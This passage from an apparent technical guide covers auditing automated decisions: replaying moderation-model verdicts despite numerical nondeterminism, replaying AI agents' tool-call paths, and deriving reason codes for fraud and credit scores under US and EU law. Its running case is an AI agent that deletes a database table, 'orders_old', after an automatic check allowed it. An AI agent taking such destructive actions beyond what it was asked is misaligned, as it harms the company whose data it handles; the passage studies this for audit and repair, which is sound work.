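A yes-or-no verdict is a single token, so this check can't settle the dispute over one video. It could instead combine the verdicts on many videos to test whether the platform really used moderation model 17 that month. A second version of DiFR needs far less text but more preparation, because the platform must save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each decision. With these fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit copy. The extra storage was small, at less than one byte per token in the easier tests and about seven in a harder one.

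| Remedy | What the company needs at the decision | Cost | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant computation | The mode turned on for the whole server | 34% and 62% more time in two tests | The exact score, on the same hardware and software |
| LLM-42 | A marker on each request that must be repeatable | 2% lower speed with one such request in 11 | The exact text, on the same hardware and software |
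| DiFR | The seed, or a fingerprint for the second version | One extra pass through the model at the audit | Whether the stated model and settings probably produced the output |

### Replaying on another type of GPU

By the time of an audit, the company may have replaced its GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran three models at temperature zero on three types of Nvidia GPU. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the test.

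An earlier method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which makes rounding errors much smaller. With LayerCast, outputs differed on at most 0.51% of problems. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of additions in the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and uses only operations that every GPU should round in the same way. The outputs of those layers were identical on all three GPUs. The full text differed for one problem in one of the 12 combinations of model and test, because ReproFuse doesn't control a part of the model outside those layers. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

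This may be the most useful of the 2026 results for audits, since few companies will keep old GPUs running just to answer complaints. But ReproFuse also has to be in use when the system makes the decision, and Cooper and colleagues haven't tested it on chips from other manufacturers.

### A score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80

In a replay, the video stays online if the gap between *y* and *n* shrinks by more than 0.064 from its recorded 1.45.

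Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how much batching alone changed the gap between a small model's two highest logits. The size of the change depended heavily on the computer's number format.

| Number format | Standard deviation of the shift | 99.9% of shifts were no larger than |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, coarser steps) | 0.084 | 0.375 |
| float16 (16 bits, finer steps) | 0.011 | 0.047 |
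| float32 (32 bits) | 0.000012 | 0.000055 |

If the moderation model behaved the same way, a replay in bfloat16, a common choice, could easily reverse the decision. Fewer than one replay in 1,000 would reverse it in float16, and practically none would in float32, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation of the other two formats. The shifts in another model could be larger or smaller, partly because rounding is coarser for larger numbers.

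Moving to another type of GPU could have a similar effect. Cooper and colleagues measured a median shift of 0.063 between GPU types in bfloat16, almost exactly the amount needed to reverse this removal. If the moderation model's shifts were similar and went up as often as down, about one replay in four on a different GPU would leave the video online.

A score's sensitivity also depends on where it lies between 0 and 1:

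change in score ≈ score × (1 − score) × change in gap

A shift of 0.06 in the gap changes a score of 0.80 by about 0.01, but a score of 0.99 by only 0.0006. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in four models, each run 50 times on every prompt. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Most clear-cut videos should therefore get the same decision in every replay.

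Suppose the auditor replays the disputed video once and gets 0.795. If the platform recorded only "removed", the auditor can't tell whether rounding caused the mismatch or the record is false. If the platform also recorded the score of 0.81, the auditor can see that it followed its own rule and that rounding could account for the difference between the scores. This is another reason to store the unrounded score and both logits.

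### Replaying several times

For a score this close to the threshold, the auditor should replay the decision several times and report how often the result stays the same. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran content-moderation systems five times each, mostly at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. But individual verdicts can change even when accuracy stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested language models as judges of other models' answers, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall flip rate of 7.9% at temperature zero. Its verdict never changed on 22 of the 29 questions, but on one question the flip rate was 50%.

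More replays let the auditor estimate the rate of reversal more precisely. If the removal holds in all of 20 independent replays, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it holds in all of 300, that limit falls to 1%. A yes-or-no answer takes one token, so 300 replays of the video take little compute.

The auditor should also mix the video with other requests, in batches like those the platform normally runs. On an idle server, every replay may run in a batch of one, and 300 identical results would then be no more informative than one. If the record included the size and shape of the original batch, an auditor with the same hardware and software might even recover the exact score by filling the other places with dummy requests, as CoRun does. The platform should test this method before relying on it.

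A useful report would read, "The removal held in 262 of 300 replays, with scores from 0.78 to 0.83." This measures how stable the decision was, but not whether it was correct, because a model can misjudge a video the same way every time. The platform could use such results to decide which scores are close enough to the threshold for a person to review.

Repeated replays are even more informative for the automatic check that allowed the agent to delete the table, because it recorded a "yes" without a score. If the check allows the deletion in only 11 of 20 replays, it was almost as likely to block the deletion as to allow it. Replaying the agent's whole sequence of calls is a separate problem.

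### When a hosted model has been retired

All of these replays require access to the model. A company that runs its own model can keep the file, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to keep it available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. If that model had judged the video on 14 September and the user complained in December, nobody could replay the judgment through Anthropic's own service. BELLS-O had the same problem because xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast before the repeated runs.

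A hosted model can be difficult to replay even before the provider retires it, because the auditor can't control how requests are batched. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a test of medical decisions, a hosted model still showed some instability at temperature zero, but three of four models run locally showed none. The auditor may not be able to choose temperature zero either, as Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API. Replays at a provider's default setting may vary more. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at a temperature of 1.

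The notice period is the best time for the company to replay every decision still in dispute, along with a random sample of the others, and store the results. It could later use the sample to estimate how often decisions near the threshold would come out the same on a replay, including those it never replayed.

After the old model is retired, the auditor can still recompute 0.81 from the recorded *y* and *n*, confirm that it exceeds the threshold, and check a surviving copy of the video against its hash. The auditor can also run a newer model for a second opinion on whether the video broke the rules, but the result can't show why the old model gave 0.81.

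Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so an old model may still be available there after Anthropic retires it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, offers access to that retired model on request. It has not promised such access for its other models, so a business that must be able to replay its decisions should choose a model whose weights it can store itself.

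## Re-running an agent's sequence of tool calls

A fraud model computes one score from one set of inputs, but an agent gathers its own inputs as it works. The agent in the third running case queried the database before it deleted the table "orders_old", and the result may have influenced what it did next. An agent's decision path is the ordered series of tool calls, with their arguments and results, through which it reached a decision. To replay a path, an auditor has to choose where the tool results will come from and how much of the new path has to match the old one.

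### Today's data or stored responses

In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again. If an auditor repeats the instruction "Please tidy the database" in November, the "orders_old" table will already be gone, so the agent can't repeat the deletion and may delete another table instead.

Even harmless lookups often return something new when repeated. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) repeated recorded tool calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned the same result as before. Nearly all the others worked but returned something different. Results were identical for 90% of calls to software-development tools but only 25% of calls to government statistics tools. If an agent acts differently in a live rerun, an auditor therefore has to work out whether the agent or the data changed.

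A controlled replay avoids this by fixing the tool results. The model runs again, but when the agent repeats its query, the software returns the stored result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists what else a replay has to specify, including the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the rule for when the agent stops, and the parser that extracts the decision from the agent's text. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that without the model version and configuration, nobody can tell why a replay differed. The paper surveys studies of AI trading agents for ten kinds of audit evidence and finds that the studies recorded replays on identical inputs least often.

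Some software returns the model's stored outputs too. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) calls this replay, but "playback" is a better term because the software makes no new model calls, so it can't test whether the model would decide the same way again. Playback lets an auditor step through the original run and check that the surrounding program still produces the recorded path.

| Method | Model's outputs | Tool results | What the auditor can learn |
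|---|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | New | New | How the agent acts on today's data |
| Controlled replay | New | Stored, or from a frozen copy | How the agent acts on the original data |
| Replay from a chosen step | Stored before that step, new after it | Stored before that step, new or stored after it | How the agent tends to continue from there |
| Playback | Stored | Stored | Whether the program reproduces the recorded path |

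Starting from a chosen step keeps the replay closer to the original. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repair or Resample?* on 536 failed runs in which teams of agents had worked on web tasks. They replayed the stored steps up to the failure and ran the rest live. The same failure recurred in 81% of these replays, compared with 68% when the agents started over. Most replays reused only two or three stored steps. When they reused nine or more, the difference was 26 percentage points, compared with 13 overall. A language model judged whether the failures matched, and a check of 72 of its judgments found five clear errors.

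Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. If the database agent leaves every table alone in November, that doesn't show the problem is fixed.

### When the agent asks a new question

Stored results cover only the calls the agent made originally. Suppose the original query listed the tables with their row counts, but the replayed agent requests the date each table was last used. The replay software has no stored result to return, so the auditor needs a rule for such calls before the replay starts.

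The strictest rule is to stop the replay at the first mismatch. Luan and colleagues' system does this by comparing each call's position and content with the record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that does the same when it replays with stored responses. The auditor learns where the replay diverged from the original run, but not whether the agent would still have deleted the table.

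Nakajima's software offers a choice between stopping the replay and making a new call, which it logs as new. Making new calls lets the agent finish, but the replay then mixes old data with current data. Kamiński and colleagues return an error instead. This keeps current data out of the replay, but the agent may behave differently after an error than it would after an answer.

Their software also accepts near matches, with a similarity threshold of 0.75. That is useful in a benchmark, where two models may word the same request differently, but it is risky in an audit. One of its methods is a standard Python measure of how alike two texts are, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters. For "orders" and "orders_old", the result is:

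2 × 6 / (6 + 10) = 0.75

With a match this loose, the agent could ask for the row count of the table in daily use and get the count for the old one. Names of tables, accounts and customers should have to match exactly.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches calls to stored results by counting the calls to each tool, so the second call to a tool gets that tool's second stored result. The software raises an error if the agent calls a tool more or fewer times than the record shows. It doesn't detect when the agent calls two tools in the opposite order.

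For the deleted table, a frozen copy of the database would work better than a list of stored results. If the company has a backup from just before the deletion, the auditor can restore it in a sandbox, where the agent can run any query and delete tables without doing harm. A backup from the previous night is less reliable, because other programs may have changed the data before the deletion.

The auditor also has to reset the copy before every attempt. Suppose the agent would delete "orders_old" every time it had the chance. Without a reset, the first of 20 attempts would delete the table and the other 19 would find it missing. The auditor would count one deletion in 20 and underestimate the risk. Before each attempt, the auditor also has to clear anything the agent remembers from earlier ones and set the clock back to the time of the original deletion. Otherwise, a table that had gone unused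 for ten months at that time may appear to have gone unused for a year when the auditor runs the test in November.

### Five levels of comparison

Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels for comparing two runs, which can agree at one level and differ at another. The right-hand column gives examples for the database agent.

| Level | What has to match | A difference it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
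| Decision | The final outcome | One run deletes a table and another leaves them all |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | Only one run asks the user to confirm |
| Order of tools | Their names, order and repetitions | One run makes a backup before the deletion, another after it |
| Arguments | The order of tools and the inputs to each call | One run deletes "orders_old", another "orders" |
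| Results | All of the above except the decision, plus what each call returned | The same query returns different row counts |

Comparing the order of tool calls is a stricter test than comparing only which tools were used, because two runs can use the same tools in a different order. The decisions need to be compared separately, because a model can make the same calls and still reach a different conclusion. This happened in three of 50 invented compliance cases that Khatchadourian ran eight times each with the model GPT-OSS 20B.

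Comparison software should ignore harmless differences, such as the order of fields in a request, but flag a changed account number. It should also distinguish a run with no tool calls from one whose calls weren't recorded. The model Granite 3.3 made no tool calls in 400 compliance runs, so it scored 100% for repeating its sequence of tool calls.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an auditor has *k* runs of one case and compares them at one of the five levels. Khatchadourian defines two measures, reference agreement and unanimity, and Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* uses a third, called modal agreement here:

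reference agreement = number of other runs that match a chosen run / (k − 1)

unanimity = 1 if all k runs match, otherwise 0

modal agreement = number of runs with the most common result / k

Each measure can then be averaged over many cases. An average unanimity of 84% means that all runs matched in 84% of the cases, not that 84% of runs matched.

The three can give very different figures for the same runs. In case DQ-001, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 had to handle a trade record with a negative price. It made these calls:

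| Run | Tools, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error details, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, reference data, escalation to a person | Quarantine |
| 2 | Error details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |
| 3 | Error details, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |

The decisions agree perfectly on every measure. For the order of tools, unanimity is 0 and modal agreement is 2/3. Reference agreement is 0 if run 1 is the reference and 1/2 if run 2 is.

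Reference agreement, with the original run as the reference, suits an audit best because modal agreement can be high even when the original run was the exception. If run 1 had been the original here, the two replays would have agreed with each other but not with the run under investigation.

The number of runs also affects the result. Suppose an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, and each run is independent. The probability that all *k* runs agree is:

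0.9^k + 0.1^k

This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight runs of the same agent. Average modal agreement barely changes in this example, from 91% to 90%. But it can't fall below 1/*k*, so three runs that have nothing in common still score 33%.

Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial tasks, counting a case as consistent only if all its runs matched. Models on local computers ran each case eight times and hosted models ran it three times, so the figures don't show which group is more consistent. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the data-error task, all three decisions matched in 84% of cases, but the order of tools matched in only 26%.

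The 84% figure should be read with caution. When the parser couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's text, the program recorded "quarantine" without marking the substitution, so even the three matching decisions in DQ-001 may not all be the model's own. "Quarantine" was also this model's most common decision in 49 of the 50 cases. An agent that gives almost every case the same answer will score well on agreement even if it doesn't examine each case carefully.

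### The July 2026 replays

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran new replays for *DFAH-Bench*, this time recording arguments and results and rejecting any decision that the parser couldn't read. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented cases three times. In half of the cases, the agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate a transaction alert, and in the other half it had to fix, escalate or quarantine an error in financial data.

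Ten of the 600 runs, each from a different case, lacked a valid record. Khatchadourian excluded all three runs of each of those cases, leaving 570 runs. This left Sonnet 5 with 44 of its 50 data-error cases, one fewer than the planned minimum. The table shows average modal agreement.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
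| Full path, with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Full-path agreement of 45% is low, given that the minimum possible score is 33%. Even when all three decisions matched, the full paths differed in about two-thirds of cases for both models. Once the arguments matched, comparing the results revealed no further differences, because the simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request. Real tools might have produced further differences.

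Agents can be more consistent than this. In another test, two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, reconciled invented accounts in a workflow that required the same four operations every time. In every usable case, all eight runs reached the same decision and followed the same full path. The fixed workflow probably helped, though the models and settings also differed from those in the July test.

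### The same tools, different evidence

Case DQ-003 shows what comparing tool names can miss. A financial record lacked a CUSIP, a code that identifies North American securities. In all three runs, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up the error, consulted reference data, searched earlier fixes and escalated the case to a person, in that order. The runs therefore agreed perfectly on both decision and tool order.

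The agent escalated in all three runs, but its searches of earlier fixes returned different results. In run 1, it searched for a pattern that mentioned corporate actions, such as mergers and share splits, and found nothing. In runs 2 and 3, it searched for a slightly different pattern and found a precedent, an entry on 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation.

Full-path agreement was only 1/3, because the agent also worded its reason for escalating differently each time. An exact comparison treats a rephrased sentence and a failed search as equal differences, although only the failed search changed the information the agent had. Because a low score doesn't show how serious the differences are, it should prompt a reviewer to read the paths.

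Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, offer a way to separate the two. Before a task runs, the company defines which properties of the result matter to later steps. Two results are equivalent if those properties match:

y ≡ y′ if and only if π(y) = π(y′)

Here *y* and *y′* are the two results, and π extracts the properties that matter. For the database agent, those properties might be which tables it deleted and whether it made a backup. An auditor could also compare the paths by including whether the agent checked that a table was unused. As with explanation methods, the auditor should choose the properties before seeing the results.

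*DFAH-Bench* can't show how often such differences matter in practice. Khatchadourian used synthetic cases, no independent expert judged whether the decisions were right, and the study didn't measure whether a changed path did any harm. The missing precedent didn't change the outcome in DQ-003, but it might in another case.

An agent can repeat the same mistake, as a moderation model can. In a related test, the small model Granite 4.1 3B decided three times to investigate a difference of 2,000 cents, although the rule required it to escalate differences of 1,000 cents or more. Records can also agree perfectly when they are all missing the same calls, as Khatchadourian's deletion test showed.

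### What a replay can show about the deleted table

Suppose the auditor restores the database in a sandbox, gives the agent the original instruction and query result, and lets it choose the next step 20 times, with a reset before each attempt. The agent deletes "orders_old" in 12 of the 20 attempts, or 60% (95% confidence interval about 39% to 78%). This would suggest that such deletions are common under these conditions and that the company should expect more of them.

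The auditor can also change one thing and repeat the test. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes several such changes, including replacing a tool result. For example, the auditor could edit the query result to show that another program had used the table that morning. If the agent then deleted the table in only 1 of 20 attempts, the information would clearly affect its decision. If it still deleted the table in 12, it would probably have done so even if the original query result had contained a warning.

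Shah's method can also help find the step at which the deletion became likely. It makes the agent choose again at each step and counts how often the bad outcome follows. A new choice at an early step also leads to new choices later, so an unimportant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. If the agent nearly always deletes the table once it has seen the query result, but often leaves it intact when it can choose a different query, the choice of query was probably decisive. Shah tested the method on small artificial examples with known answers, and its accuracy on real incidents has not yet been shown.

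A replay can also test a repair. Chawla and Koul built six small examples of agent failures, including the deletion of a production file. They took the model's harmful request from the record and ran it through new tool code. In all six, the original code let the harmful action through and the code with a safeguard blocked it. Because they wrote the failures, safeguards and tests together, the results show that the method works but not how many faults it would find elsewhere. The company could similarly send the recorded request to delete "orders_old" through a revised permission check. This test wouldn't require the agent's model, so it would still work after the provider had retired the model.

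These tests show how the agent tends to behave under the chosen conditions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction", and only the original record can show what happened the first time. Even if the agent deleted the table in all 20 replays, a person or another program could still have deleted the original if no record identified what did. And if the agent's own log and the database server's log both showed that it had sent the delete command, 20 replays without a deletion would not clear it.

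## Producing reason codes for fraud and credit scores

A replay can confirm that model 41 gives the declined payment a score of 0.80, but it doesn't show which inputs raised the score that high. Payment companies and lenders usually summarise those inputs in reason codes. A code such as "new device" helps an analyst decide what to check first and gives the customer something specific to dispute.

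Producing a reason code takes two steps. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. Software then translates the largest contributions into labels from a fixed list. Choices in either step can change the stated reason even when the model stays the same.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Reason codes are easiest to produce for a scorecard, a kind of model that lenders used long before machine learning. A scorecard awards points for each item in a credit application and adds them up. If the total is below the pass mark, the lender refuses the application. The reasons for the refusal are the items on which the applicant lost the most points.

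To say that an applicant lost points, the lender needs a standard of comparison. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives two acceptable ones. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who passed narrowly or among all applicants. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 118 and the applicant has 75 points.

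| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who passed narrowly | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 (15 more) | 75 (35 more) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 (20 more) | 35 (25 more) |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 35 (10 more) | 45 (20 more) |

The main reason is the length of the credit history in the first comparison and the payment history in the second. The order of the reasons therefore depends on the comparison, even with a model this simple.

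### FICO's Reason Reporter

A neural network combines its inputs in many intermediate steps, so it has no list of points to read off. The credit-scoring company FICO faced this problem early because its Falcon system has used a neural network to detect card fraud since 1992. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes the company's solution, Reason Reporter, which gives fraud analysts reasons for high scores. FICO filed a patent for it in 1996.

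While FICO trains the network, Reason Reporter sorts each input's values into bins and computes the average and other statistics of past scores in each bin. For a new payment, it looks up the bin for each input and lists as reasons the inputs whose bins have past scores closest to the new payment's score. Suppose payments from new devices averaged 0.55, payments of 400 to 600 euros averaged 0.35, and payments from cards with three recent payments averaged 0.20. The disputed payment scored 0.80, which is closest to 0.55, so "new device" is listed first.

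This needs only a few lookups per payment. But the bins only show which values usually accompany high scores. They don't show how the network used those values. If most fraud from new devices happens at one merchant, that merchant's bin will also have a high average score. Reason Reporter could then list the merchant as a reason even if the network gives it almost no weight.

FICO compared its codes with those from LIME, a newer method that changes the inputs slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The two methods gave the same top three reasons in 11% of the high-scoring cases and shared two of the three in 53%. FICO's experts preferred their company's method, Reason Reporter. In one case, LIME attributed the high score to the rate of declined PINs, although no PIN had been declined. The score may have been sensitive to PIN declines, but that wouldn't explain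 why it was high for this payment. FICO was judging its own product, so its preference matters less than the low agreement, which means an auditor can get different reasons for the same score by switching methods.

### Shapley attribution step by step

Shapley attribution takes its name from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised the underlying formula for dividing joint winnings among players. The version called baseline Shapley needs a reference, which is another payment, real or invented, to compare with the disputed one. The calculation has four steps:

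1. Compute the score of the reference payment.
2. Switch its inputs, one at a time, to the values of the disputed payment, and note how much the score changes each time.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching.
4. Average the changes for each input.

With *n* inputs, there are *n*! possible orders, so the contribution of input *i* is:

contribution of i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of (score just after switching i − score just before)

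The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the fraud model is just this formula instead of several hundred trees:

score = 0.001 × amount in euros + 0.3 if the device is new

The disputed payment of 500 euros from a new device scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. The reference is a payment of 50 euros from a known device, which scores 0.05. Changing the amount raises the score to 0.50, and then changing the device raises it to 0.80, so the amount contributes 0.45 and the device 0.30. Changing the device first gives the same contributions, because the formula just adds the two terms.

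The order of switching matters when inputs interact. Suppose the extra 0.30 for a new device applied only to payments above 100 euros. If the amount were switched first, it would still add 0.45, and the device would then add 0.30. If the device were switched first, it would add nothing, because the payment would still be for 50 euros, and the amount would then add all 0.75. Averaged over the two orders, the amount adds 0.60 and the device adds 0.15.

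The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs can be switched or unswitched in 1,024 combinations, and 300 inputs in about 2 × 10^90. Companies therefore use faster algorithms for decision trees or estimate the averages from a random sample of orders. If they sample, they need to record the random seed, because otherwise two nearly equal reasons could swap places when an auditor repeats the calculation.

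### Choosing the reference

Suppose the average payment across all customers is 50 euros, but this customer usually spends 400. Both amounts are sensible references, but they give different top reasons. The table adds two more references that the model would only narrowly approve.

| Reference payment | Its score | Contribution of amount | Contribution of device | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
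| 50 euros, known device | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Amount |
| 400 euros, known device | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Device |
| 440 euros, new device | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0 | Amount |
| 740 euros, known device | 0.74 | −0.24 | 0.30 | Device |

All four rows correctly describe the same model and the same payment. "The amount was the main reason" is incomplete unless it includes the reference, such as "compared with a typical payment of 50 euros". An auditor who doesn't know the reference can't check the reason code. Worse, an employee who dislikes one reason can choose a reference that produces another.

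*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this choice for credit denials. Its example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure uses baseline Shapley to compare a refused applicant with an approved reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers considered several references, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, but illustrated the method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

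Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the boundary. A denial notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application and show the applicant where it fell short. A comparison with an excellent applicant would include differences that didn't affect the refusal. The CFPB's first method, which uses applicants who passed narrowly, also supports this choice.

Two references near the threshold can still produce different reasons, as the last two rows of the table show. Both score 0.74, just under the threshold of 0.75, but the only reason is the amount when compared with one and the device when compared with the other. To choose the closer reference, a company would have to decide what difference in euros is equivalent to a change of device. It can instead average the contributions over many narrowly approved payments. If half were like the third row and half like the fourth,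 the amount would contribute −0.09 and the device 0.15. That result depends on the mix of payments, so the company has to keep the sample it used.

In fraud detection, there is also a good case for using the customer's own usual payment as the reference, because an analyst wants to know what was out of character. The company should fix and record its choice of reference in advance, along with the method's other settings, such as the scale. The Wells Fargo procedure divides up the log-odds, which corresponds to the total *z* in a tree-based model, rather than the score between 0 and 1. When inputs interact, the two scales can rank the reasons differently.

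### Reasons that only matter together

Shapley attribution splits a joint effect between the inputs that caused it, so both may be left off a short list of reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

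| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But if credit use was misreported, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either listed factor, and the notice would give them no reason to check it.

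Ranking factors by what each would change on its own doesn't always work. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking assigns no effect to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify how it treats joint effects by the purpose of the notice. In their example, listing four reasons would avoid the problem because the list would include every factor. A lender could also run both calculations and look more closely at cases where the top reasons differ. Checking that a code is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model did, requires separate tests.

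### From contributions to codes

A company whose model has 300 inputs needs a much shorter list of reason codes, so it assigns several related inputs to each code. This grouping can change how the reasons rank. Suppose three measures of recent card activity contribute 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 to a score, and a new device contributes 0.15. The device ranks first if the company ranks the inputs separately, but if it groups the three measures under "unusual card activity", that code ranks first with a total of 0.21.

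Grouping strongly correlated inputs under one reason code is usually right. The number of payments in the past hour and the number in the past two hours carry much of the same information, and training may give most of the weight to either. Retraining the model could move that weight from one to the other with little effect on scores. A shared code would keep the stated reason from changing when nothing that matters to the customer has changed.

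The company can add up the separate Shapley contributions or, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, switch the whole group at once. Switching the whole group reduces the number of combinations and avoids some impossible ones. For example, if the software switches the hourly count to 5 while the daily count is still 2, the model has to score a payment that could not exist, and the score may be meaningless.

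Grouping inputs can also hide reasons. A company that puts half its inputs under "account activity" will report that code for nearly every decline. Inputs in a group can also cancel each other out. If one adds 0.20 and another subtracts 0.18, the group contributes only 0.02 and is left off the list of reasons. The decision record should therefore contain each input's contribution, where the method computes it, and the version of the grouping.

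The last step is to match each group to a label. A label from an old list may be close to the real factor without describing it. Regulation B, the main US rule on credit denial notices, includes sample forms with checklists of reasons. Its Appendix C, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, says that checking the closest listed factor doesn't satisfy the rule if the lender used a different one. The lender should add or substitute reasons that it commonly uses.

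### What US lenders must disclose

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a US creditor that refuses a credit application generally has to send an adverse action notice with either the principal reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to obtain them. The same applies if the creditor closes one customer's account or worsens its terms. For an application, the creditor has 30 days from receiving the complete application to send the notice, so it doesn't have to compute the reasons while the applicant waits.

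The reasons must describe factors that the creditor "actually considered or scored", according to the CFPB's commentary. The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not sufficient.

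Under the commentary, a decision record also needs to show whether a refusal came from the score, an employee's review or an automatic rule, because this determines which reasons the creditor must disclose. If an application fails the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If it passes that stage and an employee then refuses it, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must disclose that fact. The creditor can't simply copy the key factors that came with an outside agency's credit score, because the CFPB treats those as a separate disclosure.

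CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the bureau's position was that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to these decisions. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular and a related one from 2023 as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. A final rule in 2026 also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could count as discrimination because of its results.

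Neither change removed the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official commentary on notices still apply, and the commentary has no exception for models that are hard to explain. But lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit statement on this point.

The declined payment would not require an adverse action notice, even if the card were a US credit card. Regulation B's definition of adverse action (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) generally excludes refusing to authorise a transaction on an existing account at the point of sale. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives suspected fraud as an example, such as when someone uses a card excessively in a short time.

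The exclusion is narrow, however. If the bank relied on the same 0.80 to close the customer's credit account, it would probably have to give reasons. A debit card without an overdraft involves no credit, so Regulation B wouldn't apply. But advisers on BankersOnline point out that cancelling such a card because of a consumer report can require the bank to send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

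### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's rules, set out in the GDPR, apply beyond credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is permitted under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

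The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained that phrase in 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that the explanation must fit the individual case and let the person check whether the data were accurate.

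The Court also suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the declined payment, the company could write: "You paid 500 euros from a device we had not seen before. From a known device, the payment would have gone through." The simplified formula supports this, since without the extra 0.3 the score would be 0.50. Unlike a Shapley contribution, this statement doesn't depend on a reference payment. But the company still has to choose which change to mention, because the payment would also have gone through if it had been below 450 euros.

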